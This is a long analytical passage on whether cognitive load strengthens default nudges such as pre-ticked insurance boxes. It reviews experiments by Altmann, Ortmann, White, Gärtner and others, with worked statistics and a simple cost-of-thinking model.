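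The test asked for the results of the comparisons, so a person who miscalculated the fourth musician's pay but remembered their answer perfectly would fail. Recall also correlated more strongly with response time (r = 0.318) than with reported demand, so it may partly measure how conscientious people were. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), which adds an experiment on framing, reports a similar correlation (r = 0.13, p = 0.002), but it may not be comparable. That p-value fits all 548 participants, whereas for the 275 who had the complex dialogue it would be about 0.03. If the calculation did include both groups, some of the correlation could come from the difference between the two dialogues.

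### Response times, pupils and spare capacity

Response times are easy to collect online, but they are an ambiguous measure of load. In Pilli and Nallur's status quo experiment, replies took 27.6 seconds on average in the complex dialogue and 15.0 in the simple one. But the complex dialogue had longer messages and asked for reasons, so people had more to read and type whether or not they found it taxing. Time spent on the choice itself is also hard to interpret, since load can slow people down or make them rush.

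Pupil size is harder to fake and follows load from second to second. Klingner, Tversky and Hanrahan, in *Effects of Visual and Verbal Presentation on Cognitive Load*, call dilation a valid and reliable measure and recorded it during mental multiplication, digit recall and a vigilance task. They had to control for anything on the screen that could affect the pupil, such as brightness. The method works in a laboratory with an eye tracker, but not for hundreds of people on their own laptops.

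The most direct way to measure load is to test how much capacity it leaves for another task. If people holding eight digits in memory get more sums wrong than people holding one, the digits have taken up capacity that the sums need. Deck and Jahedi used arithmetic in this way. The same logic works in reverse when missed letters in a 3-back task show that the choice was drawing attention away from the letters. These checks take extra time, and sums and insurance boxes may need different mental resources, but unlike a rating, the checks don't depend on people judging their own mental load.

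Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note in *What do subjective workload scales really measure* that ratings, bodily signals and performance often disagree, and they question whether a single "workload" underlies all three. An experimenter who finds a large difference in ratings therefore can't assume the other measures would have shown it too.

### Common faults and how they show

Participants at home can write the digits down, which removes the load and produces excellent recall. The typical sign is a correct answer from a person who says the task was easy. In the amenities experiment, about ten of the 840 participants admitted to writing the pattern down. The experimenters also told people that they could forget the dots, then asked for them again at the very end. Judging by the subsample sizes, 194 people in the high-load group reproduced the pattern perfectly the second time. Some may have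 had notes, but they could also have remembered the pattern, because they had clicked it out a few minutes earlier. Excluding either the people who admitted to writing it down or these 194 didn't change the result. Pilli and Nallur excluded the 63 of 1,256 recruits who admitted to using outside tools in their status quo experiment.

Both the amenities experiment and the chatbot experiments collected load ratings after people had chosen, so the ratings may also reflect the choice itself or people's feelings about a memory test they had just failed. Pilli and Nallur had people reread their transcript first, which may help with forgetting but not with these other influences. If people who did the same load task gave different ratings depending on whether they saw a default, that would suggest the choice had affected the ratings. *Measuring cognitive load with subjective rating scales during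 problem solving* (Schmeck, Opfermann and colleagues, 2014) compared ratings taken right after each task with a single rating at the end and reported differences between them. Asking before the choice also causes a problem, because the question interrupts people and gives them a moment to recover. A separate group that does the load task and rates it without choosing anything would avoid both problems.

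The low-load group in the amenities experiment had four dots to remember. The advantage is that both groups see a pattern and expect a test, and only the difficulty differs. But if even a small load were enough to change how people treat defaults, both groups would change and the difference between them would be close to zero. Ratings near the bottom of the scale, like the 1.58 here, make this less likely but don't rule it out. Manigault, Handley and Whillock (2015), in *Assessment of Unconscious Decision Aids Applied to Complex Patient-Centered Medical Decisions*, added a third group with no dots, which makes it possible to test whether the easy pattern has any effect. They had only 173 people across nine conditions, so their finding that load didn't affect choices is weak.

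Dropping people who fail the recall test limits the analysis to those who demonstrably carried the load, but it can bias the comparison between load groups. More people fail a harder task, so more are removed from the high-load group, and not at random. Suppose making an option the default raises the share who choose it by 10 percentage points among people with good memories and 30 among people with poor ones. Suppose also that each load group is half of one and half of the other, and that load doesn't change the default effect. If everyone passes the easy test, the low-load group shows a default effect of 20 points. If only people with good memories pass the hard one, the high-load group shows an effect of 10 points, so load wrongly appears to halve the default effect.

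Unequal group sizes after exclusions are the usual sign that the exclusions may have biased the comparison, and researchers usually check by repeating the analysis with everyone included. Baror and Bar got similar results whether they analysed only trials with correct recall, allowed one small slip in the six digits, or included every trial. In the amenities experiment, 615 of the 840 people reproduced the dots exactly the first time. Most of the other 225 were presumably in the high-load group, since the low-load pattern was a straight line and easy to remember, but the default effect was much the same with and without them.

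Studies can also lose participants before the analysis starts. Of the 290 people who began Manigault and colleagues' online experiment, 117 did not finish. If a difficult memory task makes people more likely to quit, the high-load group loses its most overloaded members before the researchers test their recall.

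## The argument that load should strengthen nudges, premise by premise

The expectation that busy or tired people are easier to nudge usually rests on three premises:

1. Resisting a nudge takes Type 2 processing, which is thinking that depends on working memory.
2. Load reduces Type 2 processing.
3. Without load, people would have used Type 2 processing.

If all three premises are true, load strengthens nudges. To untick the insurance box, the traveller has to notice it, remember whether her bank account already includes travel cover, and weigh the price against the chance of cancelling. If forty minutes of rebooking have used up the attention this takes, she leaves the box ticked. But many people wouldn't think about the box even without load, so load can't affect their choice by reducing how much they think about it.

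### Two types of thinking

Since the 1970s, psychologists have developed dual-process theories, which divide thinking into two kinds. They initially described a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2, and blamed most errors on System 1. As *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* explains, most theorists now draw a narrower distinction, in which Type 2 processing, unlike Type 1, needs working memory. They no longer treat Type 1 processing as a source of error, since quick answers are often good.

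De Ridder and colleagues describe the default-interventionist model as the most common account of how Type 1 and Type 2 processing fit together. In this model, people go with a quick Type 1 answer unless they are able and willing to make the effort of Type 2 processing. ("Default" here refers to how people normally think, not to pre-ticked boxes.) Because the model doesn't specify how often people make that effort, it is consistent with load strengthening a nudge and with load having no effect. *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* used the model to predict that a memory load would not change the effect of a default, and its experiment found no change.

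A theory that fits both results is hard to test, and critics have made a similar complaint about dual-process research on moral judgment. In the trolley problem, people decide whether to divert a runaway train so that it kills one worker instead of five. Researchers often attribute diverting the train to deliberate reasoning about consequences, and refusing to a quick emotional reaction. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that this inference works only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes. When half of a group would divert the train, half may have reasoned and half reacted, or everyone may have answered at random. Researchers who infer the process from the answers can't then use those answers to test the theory.

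The same problem comes up with defaults. The traveller could keep the insurance after a careful comparison, or untick the box out of habit, so her choice doesn't reveal which type of processing she used. Researchers need separate evidence of thinking, such as how long people looked at the options. Quinlan and Cohen's criticism doesn't undermine the narrower claim that some thinking needs working memory. People score lower on arithmetic when they have to remember digits, which is good evidence for that claim.

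### Resisting without much thought

Some kinds of thinking do weaken defaults. *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* cites experiments by Steffel and colleagues in which a default had less effect on people who first stated what they wanted. De Ridder and colleagues mention another experiment in which the default effect disappeared after people listed good points of the non-default option.

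Thinking harder may not be enough to weaken a default. In the second experiment in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?*, half of the participants were told to deliberate before they chose amenities for their imaginary flat. The experimenters expected this to weaken the default effect, but it did not. Deliberating changed which amenities people chose, whether or not the amenities were preselected. So it probably matters what people think about, since someone who considers carefully whether she wants solar-powered outdoor lighting may still never ask why the box was already ticked.

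People also resist nudges with very little thought. De Ridder and colleagues describe a supermarket that moved its whole-wheat bread to a more convenient spot, with no effect on sales, presumably because customers bought the bread they always bought. In another study, the soda size people chose depended on how thirsty and health-conscious they were, with or without a nudge. In both cases, people already knew what they wanted. Similarly, a traveller who never buys insurance can untick a pre-ticked insurance box automatically, and there's no reason to think that load would stop her.

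De Ridder and colleagues suggest that nudges work best on people with weak or conflicting preferences, and least on people who strongly want or don't want the nudged option. If they are right, the premise that resisting a nudge requires Type 2 processing applies mainly to people whose preferences are weak or conflicting.

### Load can make people stop looking

The best evidence for the argument comes from an experiment that measured people's attention as well as their choices. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2019), in *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers*, gave 564 participants at the University of Bonn two tasks. In each of 20 rounds, participants memorized a number and typed it in 30 seconds later. During those 30 seconds they could also pick the largest of three sums, each of six numbers. One sum was already selected, and participants knew that the computer had picked it at random.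 Remembering the number earned €0.40 and finding the largest sum earned €0.10. Half of the participants had to remember two-digit numbers and half had to remember seven-digit numbers.

In the main version, the sums appeared only while a participant held down a key, so the experimenters could tell whether she was looking at them. People remembering two digits kept the default in 31.8% of rounds, about as often as it was correct (30%). People remembering seven digits kept it in 60.0%. The seven-digit group looked at the sums for 13.2 seconds on average, compared with 25.8 for the two-digit group, and never looked in 32.1% of rounds, compared with 2.5%. Nearly all the extra rounds in which they kept the default were ones where it was wrong.

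However, the experiment was set up so that people with little to remember would think harder than most people do about an insurance checkbox. They were sitting in a laboratory with 30 seconds to fill and money to earn, and those remembering two digits solved 83.6% of the sums, almost as many as the 86% they had solved with no number to remember.

People with seven digits to remember also had a good reason to ignore the sums, since remembering the number paid four times as much. The rounds in which they never looked at the sums account for about 70% of the increase in default-keeping. When the experimenters kept the sums on the screen, default-keeping fell to 40.6% of rounds among people with seven digits, compared with 30.2% among people with two. The seven-digit group solved more sums than before but remembered fewer numbers, so they earned about the same.

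This second version also allows an estimate of susceptibility, because a third set of participants saw the same sums with nothing preselected. In the rounds where they made a choice, they picked the option that was the default for the others 27.5% of the time with seven digits and 28.5% with two. So making it the default added about 13 percentage points under the heavier load and about 2 under the lighter one, an interaction of about 11 points. The insurance box is closer to this version than to the one with the key, because the traveller can't avoid seeing it.

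The load affected some people more than others. In the version with the key, people who scored below the median on a short reasoning test kept the default 31.4 points more often under the heavier load, compared with 11.7 points for those who scored above it. There was no increase among the top quarter of scorers.

The published version, *Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers* (2022), reports that payment also affects how people divide their attention and how often they stay passive. Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht (2023) judged its findings robust in *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)*. In a later experiment, *The Double Dividend of Nudges* (2024), Altmann and colleagues found that good defaults free up attention for other tasks, so a busy person who relies on them may be using her attention well.

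### When people weren't going to think anyway

Outside such experiments, people often decide quickly even with no load and no time limit. White et al. asked 122 people online whether they wanted to donate a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity, and they took 3.75 seconds on average to decide. If the traveller spends three seconds on the insurance page, load can't reduce their thinking by much.

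Still, a few seconds may be enough to resist a default. In their next two experiments, White et al. gave some people two seconds to decide about an imaginary donation and let others take as long as they liked, about six seconds on average.

| Share who donated | Donating not the default | Donating the default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, 2 seconds | 31% | 73% | 42 points |
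| Second experiment, no limit | 57% | 50% | −7 points |
| Third experiment, 2 seconds | 32% | 86% | 54 points |
| Third experiment, no limit | 57% | 74% | 17 points |

The interactions are very large, at 49 and 37 points, but imprecisely estimated. The second experiment had about 30 people per group, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 83 points.

Two seconds may be too short to read the question and click on the other option. White et al. recognize this possibility, which would produce a large default effect even if everybody had a firm opinion. Load doesn't stop anyone from clicking, so a tired traveller who isn't rushed is probably more like the people without a time limit.

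### A model of when thinking is worth the effort

The premise that people would otherwise have thought about the choice can be put more precisely by asking how much thinking is worth doing. Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021), in *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, use a simple model for this. Suppose that thinking for t seconds improves the expected result of a choice by r(t), and that each second costs c, which is what the person could have gained by spending it on something else. She thinks for the time t that maximizes

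r(t) − ct

If that time is zero, she keeps the default.

The formula for r(t) below and all the numbers are invented to illustrate how load could matter:

r(t) = B(1 − e^(−kt)), with c = 0.5

B is the most she can gain by thinking, and k is how fast thinking pays off. The first moment of thought gains Bk per second, so thinking is worth starting only if Bk is greater than c. If it is, setting the slope of r(t) equal to c gives the best time to stop:

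t = ln(Bk / c) / k

Suppose load makes her thinking less productive and lowers k from 0.1 to 0.04.

| Stake | Thinking time without load (k = 0.1) | Thinking time under load (k = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| B = 4 | none, keeps the default | none, keeps the default |
| B = 10 | about 7 seconds | none, keeps the default |
| B = 100 | about 30 seconds | about 52 seconds |

Load makes her stop thinking only when B is between 5 and 12.5. Below 5, the choice isn't worth thinking about even without load, and above 12.5, it's worth thinking about even under load. So the argument that load strengthens defaults works only for choices of middling importance.

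With the large stake, load makes her think for longer, and she still chooses for herself, though a little worse, gaining 87.5 of the possible 100 instead of 95. This is one more reason not to read too much into response times, such as the longer ones that Pilli and Nallur recorded with their complex chatbot dialogue. Load could also make each second of thinking more effortful, for example because she has to keep repeating a number to herself. If c rises from 0.5 to 1.25 and k stays at 0.1, she again ignores every choice with a stake below 12.5, but she thinks about the large stake for 21 seconds instead of 30.

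The model assumes that people know roughly what is at stake before they start thinking, but the traveller may have no idea whether insurance is likely to save her £10 or £1,000. Evidence from Medicare Part D, the public prescription-drug insurance in the United States, suggests that this is a real problem. According to *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, people whose default plan suited them badly took far less medication than people whose default suited them well. Yet few people chose a plan actively, and passing changes in the same person's attention accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in who did. If hardly anyone is choosing, load can't reduce active choice by much. But if choosing depends on having attention to spare at the right moment, someone may miss the chance in a busy month.

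### Forty-five seconds with nothing else to do

Ortmann and colleagues tested the model by reducing the effort of thinking. In their online experiment, 202 students at the University of Technology Sydney each made 12 insurance choices. In each round the computer filled a grid of 100 squares, some white and the rest in four colours, and showed the student ten of them. It would then draw one square from the whole grid. If the square was coloured, the student lost 100 of her 200 tokens unless she had insured against that colour. She could buy no insurance, or insure against the most common colour among the ten visible squares, the two most common, and so on up to all four. The insurance was slightly overpriced on average, and the computerized seller had access to the whole grid, so the student had some reason to distrust it.

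Every round started with no cover selected for about half of the students and with full cover selected for the others. Some students worked at their own pace. The others had to stay on each decision screen for exactly 45 seconds, so they gained nothing by hurrying, and they could change their choice as often as they liked during that time.

| Average number of colours insured | No cover preselected | Full cover preselected | Default effect |
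|---|---|---|---|
| Own pace | 2.07 | 2.57 | 0.50 |
| Fixed 45 seconds | 2.33 | 2.26 | −0.07 |

When students chose at their own pace, they bought more insurance if full cover was preselected (p = 0.002), mainly because more of them accepted whatever was already selected. The difference disappeared with the fixed wait. The interaction is 0.57 colours (p = 0.010), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 1.00.

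The experiment supports the premise that thinking helps people resist a default, at least when the choice is a calculation. It also counts against the premise that people without load would have done the thinking. These students had nothing to remember, yet they took only 16 seconds on average and made almost half of their choices within 10 seconds. The default influenced them until the experimenters made them wait. The experiment did not test how much more the default would have influenced them under load.

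The result needs replication. Ortmann and colleagues planned for 57 students per group, which is enough to detect the default effect but not a typical interaction, so the 0.57 is probably an overestimate. Each session also had only one version of the experiment, and the version with full cover and a fixed wait ran in just two sessions, so some of the difference could come from who signed up for them.

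The published version, *Defaults and cognitive effort* (2023), reaches the same conclusion. It also reports that students who took longer were more likely to move away from the default, whereas the draft found no significant link between decision time and accepting the default. The new correlation is weak evidence either way, because changing the cover takes extra clicks and therefore extra time.

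Earlier experiments found that decision time made no difference to default effects. White et al. think those experiments varied it too little, or only among people who were already taking plenty of time. In a study of light bulbs, the quick deciders took about 20 seconds and the slow ones about a minute. In Steffel and colleagues' study of amenities, people advised to take at least a minute took about as long as everybody else, close to five minutes. Ortmann and colleagues raised the time from 16 seconds to 45, and White et al. cut it from about six seconds to two, so both varied times that were already short.

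### Three reasons to keep a default

Saving effort is only one explanation of the default effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues distinguish three, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment, and these lead to different predictions about load.

Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, separate the mechanical effort of opting out, such as filling in a form, from the effort of finding out whether to opt out. For the traveller, the mechanical effort is one tap, which is as easy when she's tired. To find out whether the policy is any good, she has to read the terms, and load makes that harder. So if ease explains the default effect, load should strengthen it, provided that people would otherwise have read the terms. Ease is a weaker explanation for Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire results, because students had to tick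 an answer whether or not they kept the status quo.

Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation. The predicted effect of load depends on whether inferring that recommendation takes thought. If people infer it automatically, they will still do so under load, and may welcome the advice. If they have to work out who set the default and why, load should weaken the default effect.

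Distrusting a default probably takes thought as well. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that defaults work less well on people who don't trust whoever set them. De Ridder and colleagues describe experiments in which preselected university courses were more popular when students learned that the administration had preselected them. A rested traveller may remember that the airline earns money from insurance and discount its apparent advice, while a tired one just sees a ticked box. So load could make her more likely to accept the insurance even though it makes her worse at working out what the box means.

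Endowment means that people feel they already have the default option, so giving it up feels like a loss. If this feeling is automatic, load should strengthen it only if people normally reason themselves out of it, and otherwise should not change it. But the feeling may partly depend on what people think about, for instance if they look first for reasons to keep what they have. In that case, load could weaken the feeling by making it harder to think of those reasons.

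Altmann and colleagues' experiment with sums comes close to isolating the effect of ease. Participants knew that the default was random, so they had no reason to take it as advice, and they were unlikely to feel that they owned a sum. The clear effect of load is therefore unsurprising, but it may not carry over to a pension plan whose default people take as advice from their employer.

The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, however, did not find larger default effects in studies where the default saved more effort. Two trained coders rated how far each study's design involved each of the three explanations, scoring ease and endorsement from 0 to 2 and endowment as yes or no. The default effect was 0.32 standard deviations larger for each point of endorsement (p = 0.038) and 0.31 larger when endowment was involved (p = 0.044). The estimate for ease was −0.05 per point (p = 0.75).

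That is weak evidence against ease. The standard error is 0.15, so the data are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.24 per point, which is three-quarters of the estimate for endorsement. The coders also had to judge from published descriptions how much effort a default saved, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Jachimowicz and colleagues themselves urge caution, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. They contrast this with Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards but later needed a notarized statement. An experiment like Ortmann and colleagues', which changed how much effort thinking took and kept the rest of the choice the same, is a better way to find out whether effort matters. But it covers only one kind of choice, made by students, while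 the meta-analysis covers many kinds.

### Not wanting to know

People may also keep a default because they would rather not learn what is wrong with it. Momsen and Schneider (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning, Information Avoidance, and Default Bias*, studied this online with about 2,300 Americans. Participants first divided an imaginary $100 among charities and political organizations and named the one they supported least. Then they chose between two ways of splitting a $100 donation, which the experimenters would pay for one participant in a hundred. One option gave the most to their favourite charity but sent $12 to two organizations they had declined to support. The other gave $5 less to their favourite and nothing to those two. At first, participants saw only who would get the two largest shares, which made the option with the unwanted organizations look better.

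That option then became the default for some participants, either because the computer picked it or because they had picked it themselves based on this partial information. The others had no default. Half of the participants then saw the full list of recipients, and the other half could reveal it for free by clicking a button.

Among people who saw the full list, 49.6% chose the option with the unwanted organizations when there was no default, and 76.0% chose it when it was the default. When people had to click for the details, 90% kept the default. Among those who hadn't clicked far enough to see an unwanted organization, 98% kept it, compared with 65% of those who had.

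Momsen and Schneider conclude that information avoidance increases the default effect by 14 or 15 percentage points. But that figure compares only people who had a default, and hiding the details probably also made the same option more popular among people without one. Judging by the reductions they report, roughly three-quarters of the people without a default who hadn't seen an unwanted organization chose that option, well above the 49.6% among those who saw everything. So the default effect may have grown by much less than 14 points, or not at all.

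People with a default also gave less weight to what they learned. Seeing an unwanted organization lowered the share choosing that option by 33 to 37 percentage points when there was no default, and by 22 to 28 points when that option was the default. It made no difference whether the computer or the participant had picked the default, so people were probably not treating it as a recommendation. Some of the gap could reflect differences in who clicked, since participants chose whether to do so.

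Momsen and Schneider didn't vary load, and their results could support either side of the argument. Most people with a default skipped free information a few clicks away even without load, so load could not have reduced their thinking much. But about a quarter clicked far enough to find an unwanted organization, and they were much more likely to switch. If load stopped these people from clicking, more of them would keep the default.

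## Experiments on defaults while the mind is occupied

The amenities experiment in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* is the most direct test of whether load strengthens defaults. It varied the default and the load separately, with preregistered predictions and analysis, and found a very large default effect but no sign that load changed it.

### Fourteen green amenities

The 840 participants, all UK nationals, imagined that they had just rented a newly built flat and were about to sign the contract. The landlord offered 14 energy- or water-saving extras, such as double glazing, a smart thermostat and low-flow toilets. Half of the participants saw 14 empty boxes, and ticking one added £2 to £8 to the monthly rent. The others saw 14 ticked boxes and a rent that already included everything, and unticking one took £2 to £8 off. Each extra had the same price in both versions, so only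 the starting point differed. Half of each group held the easy dot pattern in mind while they decided, and the other half held the hard one.

People who started with ticked boxes ended up with 11.75 extras on average, compared with 5.60 for people who started with empty boxes. That difference is about 2.1 standard deviations, three times the average effect in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. To get a large effect, the experimenters used a scenario in which Steffel and colleagues had found large default effects, and they preselected either all of the extras or none.

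Cognitive load made almost no difference to the default effect (interaction F = 0.002, p = 0.964). The other reported statistics imply that the harder dot pattern changed the number of extras by about 0.1 in each version, in the same direction, so the default effect changed by about 0.02 extras. The result was much the same among the 461 people who had not guessed that the dots and the flat were connected.

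### What the null result rules out

The experimenters also ran an equivalence test with bounds of d = ±0.3, which they took to be about one extra more or less. Among people who started with ticked boxes, the difference between the two load groups was well inside those bounds (p = 0.004). But the test left out people who started with empty boxes, so it doesn't test the interaction between load and the default.

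The published averages are enough to check the interaction itself. With about 210 people in each of the four groups:

variance terms: 2 × (2.56² + 3.22²) ≈ 33.8

standard error = √(33.8 / 210) ≈ 0.40 extras

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.8 to +0.8 extras. The 90% interval, which is used to test equivalence, runs from about −0.7 to +0.7, so the interaction also passes the experimenters' own equivalence test. Across 14 boxes, 0.8 extras is about 6 percentage points per box, compared with a default effect of 44 points per box. So the experiment is good evidence that this load changed this default effect by no more than about an eighth. An interaction of 11 points, like the one in the second version of Altmann and colleagues' experiment with sums, would have been clearly detectable.

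Load could hardly have made people with ticked boxes keep more extras, because they kept nearly 12 of 14 and many probably kept all 14. The people with empty boxes are more informative because they had plenty of room to tick fewer. If load makes people stay with whatever is in front of them, they should have ticked fewer than 5.6 boxes. The harder pattern changed their total by about 0.1, and the data are hard to reconcile with a change of more than about 0.7.

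Another weakness is that every participant had some dots to remember. The second study in the same paper allows a comparison, because its participants came from the same online panel and saw the same list of extras with no dots to remember. Among those who got no special instructions, the reported statistics imply a default effect of about 5.4 extras, compared with 6.15 for people with dots. The difference of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.6. This comparison is weak because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, but it leaves open the possibility that any memory task, even four dots in a line, strengthens a default slightly.

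The choice was also imaginary. If the average extra costs £5, the default shifted people's choices by about £30 a month, which is a lot of money for a real tenant. The participants earned 60 pence whatever they ticked, so they had little reason to think hard with or without the dots. The experimenters' explanation is that people were relying on Type 1 processing anyway. If that is right, load might still matter for choices that people normally think about. Alternatively, the dots may have left people enough attention to read a list of household fittings, in which case a heavier load might have made a difference.

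The paper ends with a stronger claim, that "people with less cognitive capacity will not be more vulnerable" to defaults. Its data don't support this, because the experimenters only changed how busy people were for a few minutes and didn't measure anyone's capacity. Other evidence is mixed. In Altmann and colleagues' experiment, load had a much larger effect on people with low scores on a reasoning test. But *Default nudges in snacking*, by Franken, Briers and colleagues, reports two field experiments in which cognitive capacity did not change how much defaults affected people's choice of snack. Unhealthy defaults influenced those choices, while healthy ones seemed not to.

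### Telling people to think

If load doesn't strengthen a default, more thought might still weaken it. In the second amenities study, the experimenters told half of the 372 participants to think carefully, to take as much time as they liked, and that they would be asked for at least three reasons for their choices. They predicted that this would shrink the default effect by a fifth, or about one extra, and recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

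The paper gives averages for each default and for each set of instructions, but not for the four combinations. These can be worked out approximately from the reported tests:

| Average number of extras | Boxes start empty | Boxes start ticked | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 6.0 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Told to deliberate | 4.9 | 10.7 | 5.8 |

People who deliberated chose about one fewer extra (7.80 against 8.76, averaged over both defaults), perhaps because they paid more attention to the prices. The default effect was slightly larger among people who deliberated, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.501). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to +1.4 extras, so deliberation is unlikely to have weakened the default effect by a whole extra.

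A second analysis of the same data used a Poisson model, which compares ratios, and gave an interaction (p = 0.067) in the opposite direction to the prediction. Ticked boxes multiplied the number of extras by about 1.9 without instructions and by about 2.2 with them. If the interaction is real, deliberation strengthened the default.

The prediction came from Steffel, Williams and Pogacar's 2016 experiments on using defaults ethically, in which defaults had less effect when people stated their preferences first. According to *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?*, this seems to have been because stating their preferences led people to consider both sides more evenly.

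Steffel and colleagues' participants worked out what they wanted first, so they could compare the default with that. Participants in the amenities study had to justify their final choice, and it's easy to find three reasons for keeping double glazing that is already on the list. By this reasoning, deciding about insurance before she saw the ticked box would protect the traveller with the cancelled flight better than looking at the box for longer. Load could still hurt her if it made her forget her decision. None of these experiments combined a memory load with stating preferences first, so there is no direct evidence on that.

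A default still seems to work when people are told that someone has set it to influence them. *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* lists several studies, including Steffel and colleagues', in which nudges still worked after such a disclosure, and two by Paunov and colleagues in which some disclosures made defaults more effective. The paper's explanation is that a disclosure matters only if people take it into account when they choose.

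### Time limits and the status quo

The amenities experimenters knew of only one earlier test, which used time pressure. Gärtner (2018), in *The prosociality of intuitive decisions depends on the status quo*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,649 people. They played a simple form of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another, who has no say. The only options were a generous split and a selfish one. The generous split was the status quo for some participants, the selfish split was for others, and a third group had no status quo. Some people had to decide quickly.

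Time pressure made people more selfish when there was no status quo, and had no effect on their choices when there was one. Whether time pressure strengthened the status quo depends on whether the two status quos are compared with each other or with no status quo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people choose the generous split when it is the status quo and 40% choose it when the selfish split is the status quo, with or without time pressure. The status quo then makes a difference of 20 points in both cases, so the interaction is zero. Now suppose that 50% choose the generous split when there is no status quo, and that time pressure lowers this to 40%. Compared with that group, the effect of the generous status quo rises from 10 points to 20 under time pressure, and the effect of the selfish one falls from 10 points to 0.

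The first comparison is the usual one for susceptibility because it measures how much choices depend on which option is preselected. But the second matters to a charity deciding whether to add a default to a form that has none. Gärtner also found that people chose the status quo faster than the alternative, whichever option was the status quo. This may be because staying put takes less thought, or because people who already liked the status quo had less to think about.

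White et al. got the opposite result, with much larger default effects when people had two seconds to decide about a donation. Their first experiment, which had no time limit, also seems to support this. Overall, 50% of people donated when donating was the default and 48% when it wasn't, but the default increased donations among people who decided in less than 1.6 seconds and reduced them among people who took longer than 3.9 seconds.

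However, the layout of the page could have produced this pattern on its own. People had to click on a smiley face to depart from the default, but not to keep it. Switching therefore took longer, so the slow group would contain more people who had switched. These were the people who declined when donating was the default and those who gave when it wasn't. White et al. recognize that the choice may affect decision time, so they went on to impose time limits.

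Their fourth experiment used a representative American sample of 637 people, some of whom didn't know how long they had. The default had more influence when time was short, even for those people. So feeling rushed is probably not the main cause, though people may still have had too little time to click.

### When the default is wrong

The amenities experiment had no right answers, so it could not show whether load made people worse at spotting a bad default. Altmann and colleagues could test this because one of their three sums was always the largest, and the computer preselected it in 6 of the 20 rounds. In the version where people had to hold down a key to see the sums, they kept the default this often:

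| | Two digits to remember | Seven digits to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Default was correct | 84.0% | 87.9% |
| Default was wrong | 9.4% | 48.1% |

The heavier load barely changed how often people kept a correct default, but made them five times as likely to keep a wrong one. This is partly because people already kept a correct default 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase. People who ignored the sums also kept the default whether it was right or wrong, so a random default harmed them in most rounds. A default that was right nine times out of ten would have harmed them very little.

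Paying more for the sums reduced the effect of load. The published version of the experiment, tabulated in the replication report by Bachler and colleagues, added conditions with higher pay for the sums relative to the memory task. At the original pay, people remembering seven digits did not look at the sums at all in about 31% of rounds. At the highest relative pay this fell to about 12%, still well above the 2.5% for people remembering two digits. This roughly fits the idea that people weigh the stakes against the effort, as in Ortmann and colleagues' model, and it suggests that load most impairs choices that people consider minor.

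In *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Default Nudges on Decision‐Making*, Erfanian, Meunier and Gajewski (2026) used a task closer to a real job. They gave online participants an audit task that other researchers had used to measure professional scepticism, the practice of questioning a company's accounts rather than taking the evidence at face value. Participants had to remember dot patterns at the same time, and a pilot study had established which patterns imposed a low load and which a high one. Some participants also saw a preselected answer, which either matched the most probable answer or didn't.

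Erfanian and colleagues found that cognitive load slowed people down but had no other effect. Under load, defaults that matched the most probable answer made people faster and more accurate, while defaults that didn't match made them less accurate. They conclude that defaults can support judgment under strain in some situations and introduce risks in others.

That is sensible advice for anyone designing audit software, but it doesn't establish that load made people more susceptible to the default. That would require the default to have a larger effect under load, and a good default may help people just as much without load. There is also some reason to doubt that load left people in greater need of help here, because load alone did not reduce their accuracy. They apparently compensated by taking longer, which an auditor with a deadline may not be able to do.

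In both experiments, unlike the amenities study, people could work out the answers with effort. If load strengthens defaults at all, it's most likely to do so in tasks like these, where people who weren't under load would have done the calculation. Choosing a smart thermostat for an imaginary flat is mostly a matter of taste, which may not need much working memory.

### How the default changes the choice

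A default may also work by making an option look better, which would be another reason for load not to matter. Sullivan, Breslav and colleagues (2025), in *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices*, tracked people's eye movements while they chose between two options, and modelled how they reached a decision. The default raised the value that people gave the option while they were considering it, rather than prompting the quick, shortcut decisions the researchers had expected. If people look at both options and like the preselected one more, they aren't resisting the default, so load has no resistance to weaken. The finding applies to simple choices between two things, and may not hold for a pension plan with forty funds.

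Cappelletti, Mittone and Ploner (2014), in *Are default contributions sticky?*, studied defaults in a public goods game, where each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. More people chose a suggested contribution when it was also the default. The researchers examined whether people took the default as information about what to do, and whether it changed what they expected others to give. Neither seemed to be the main reason, so the default had some effect of its own. If that effect doesn't depend on working out what the default means or what other people will do, it should be about as strong when a player's mind is occupied. This is an inference from the mechanism, and much weaker evidence than a test with a memory load.

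In the amenities experiment, people who started with ticked boxes changed only 2.25 of them, while people who started with empty boxes changed 5.60. The experimenters inferred that effort probably did not cause the default effect, since unticking a box takes as much effort as ticking one. They thought it more likely that people were reluctant to give up extras they felt they already had.

But the same numbers would appear if people liked most of the extras. If people would choose 8.7 extras without any influence from the starting point, which is halfway between the two averages, then people with ticked boxes kept about 3 too many, people with empty boxes ticked about 3 too few, and the default had an equal effect in both directions. A third group that had to answer yes or no for each extra, with nothing preselected, would have helped to settle this. Without one, the experiment provides little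 evidence about whether effort or a sense of ownership keeps people at the default, so it can't explain why load had no effect.

### Defaults that free up attention

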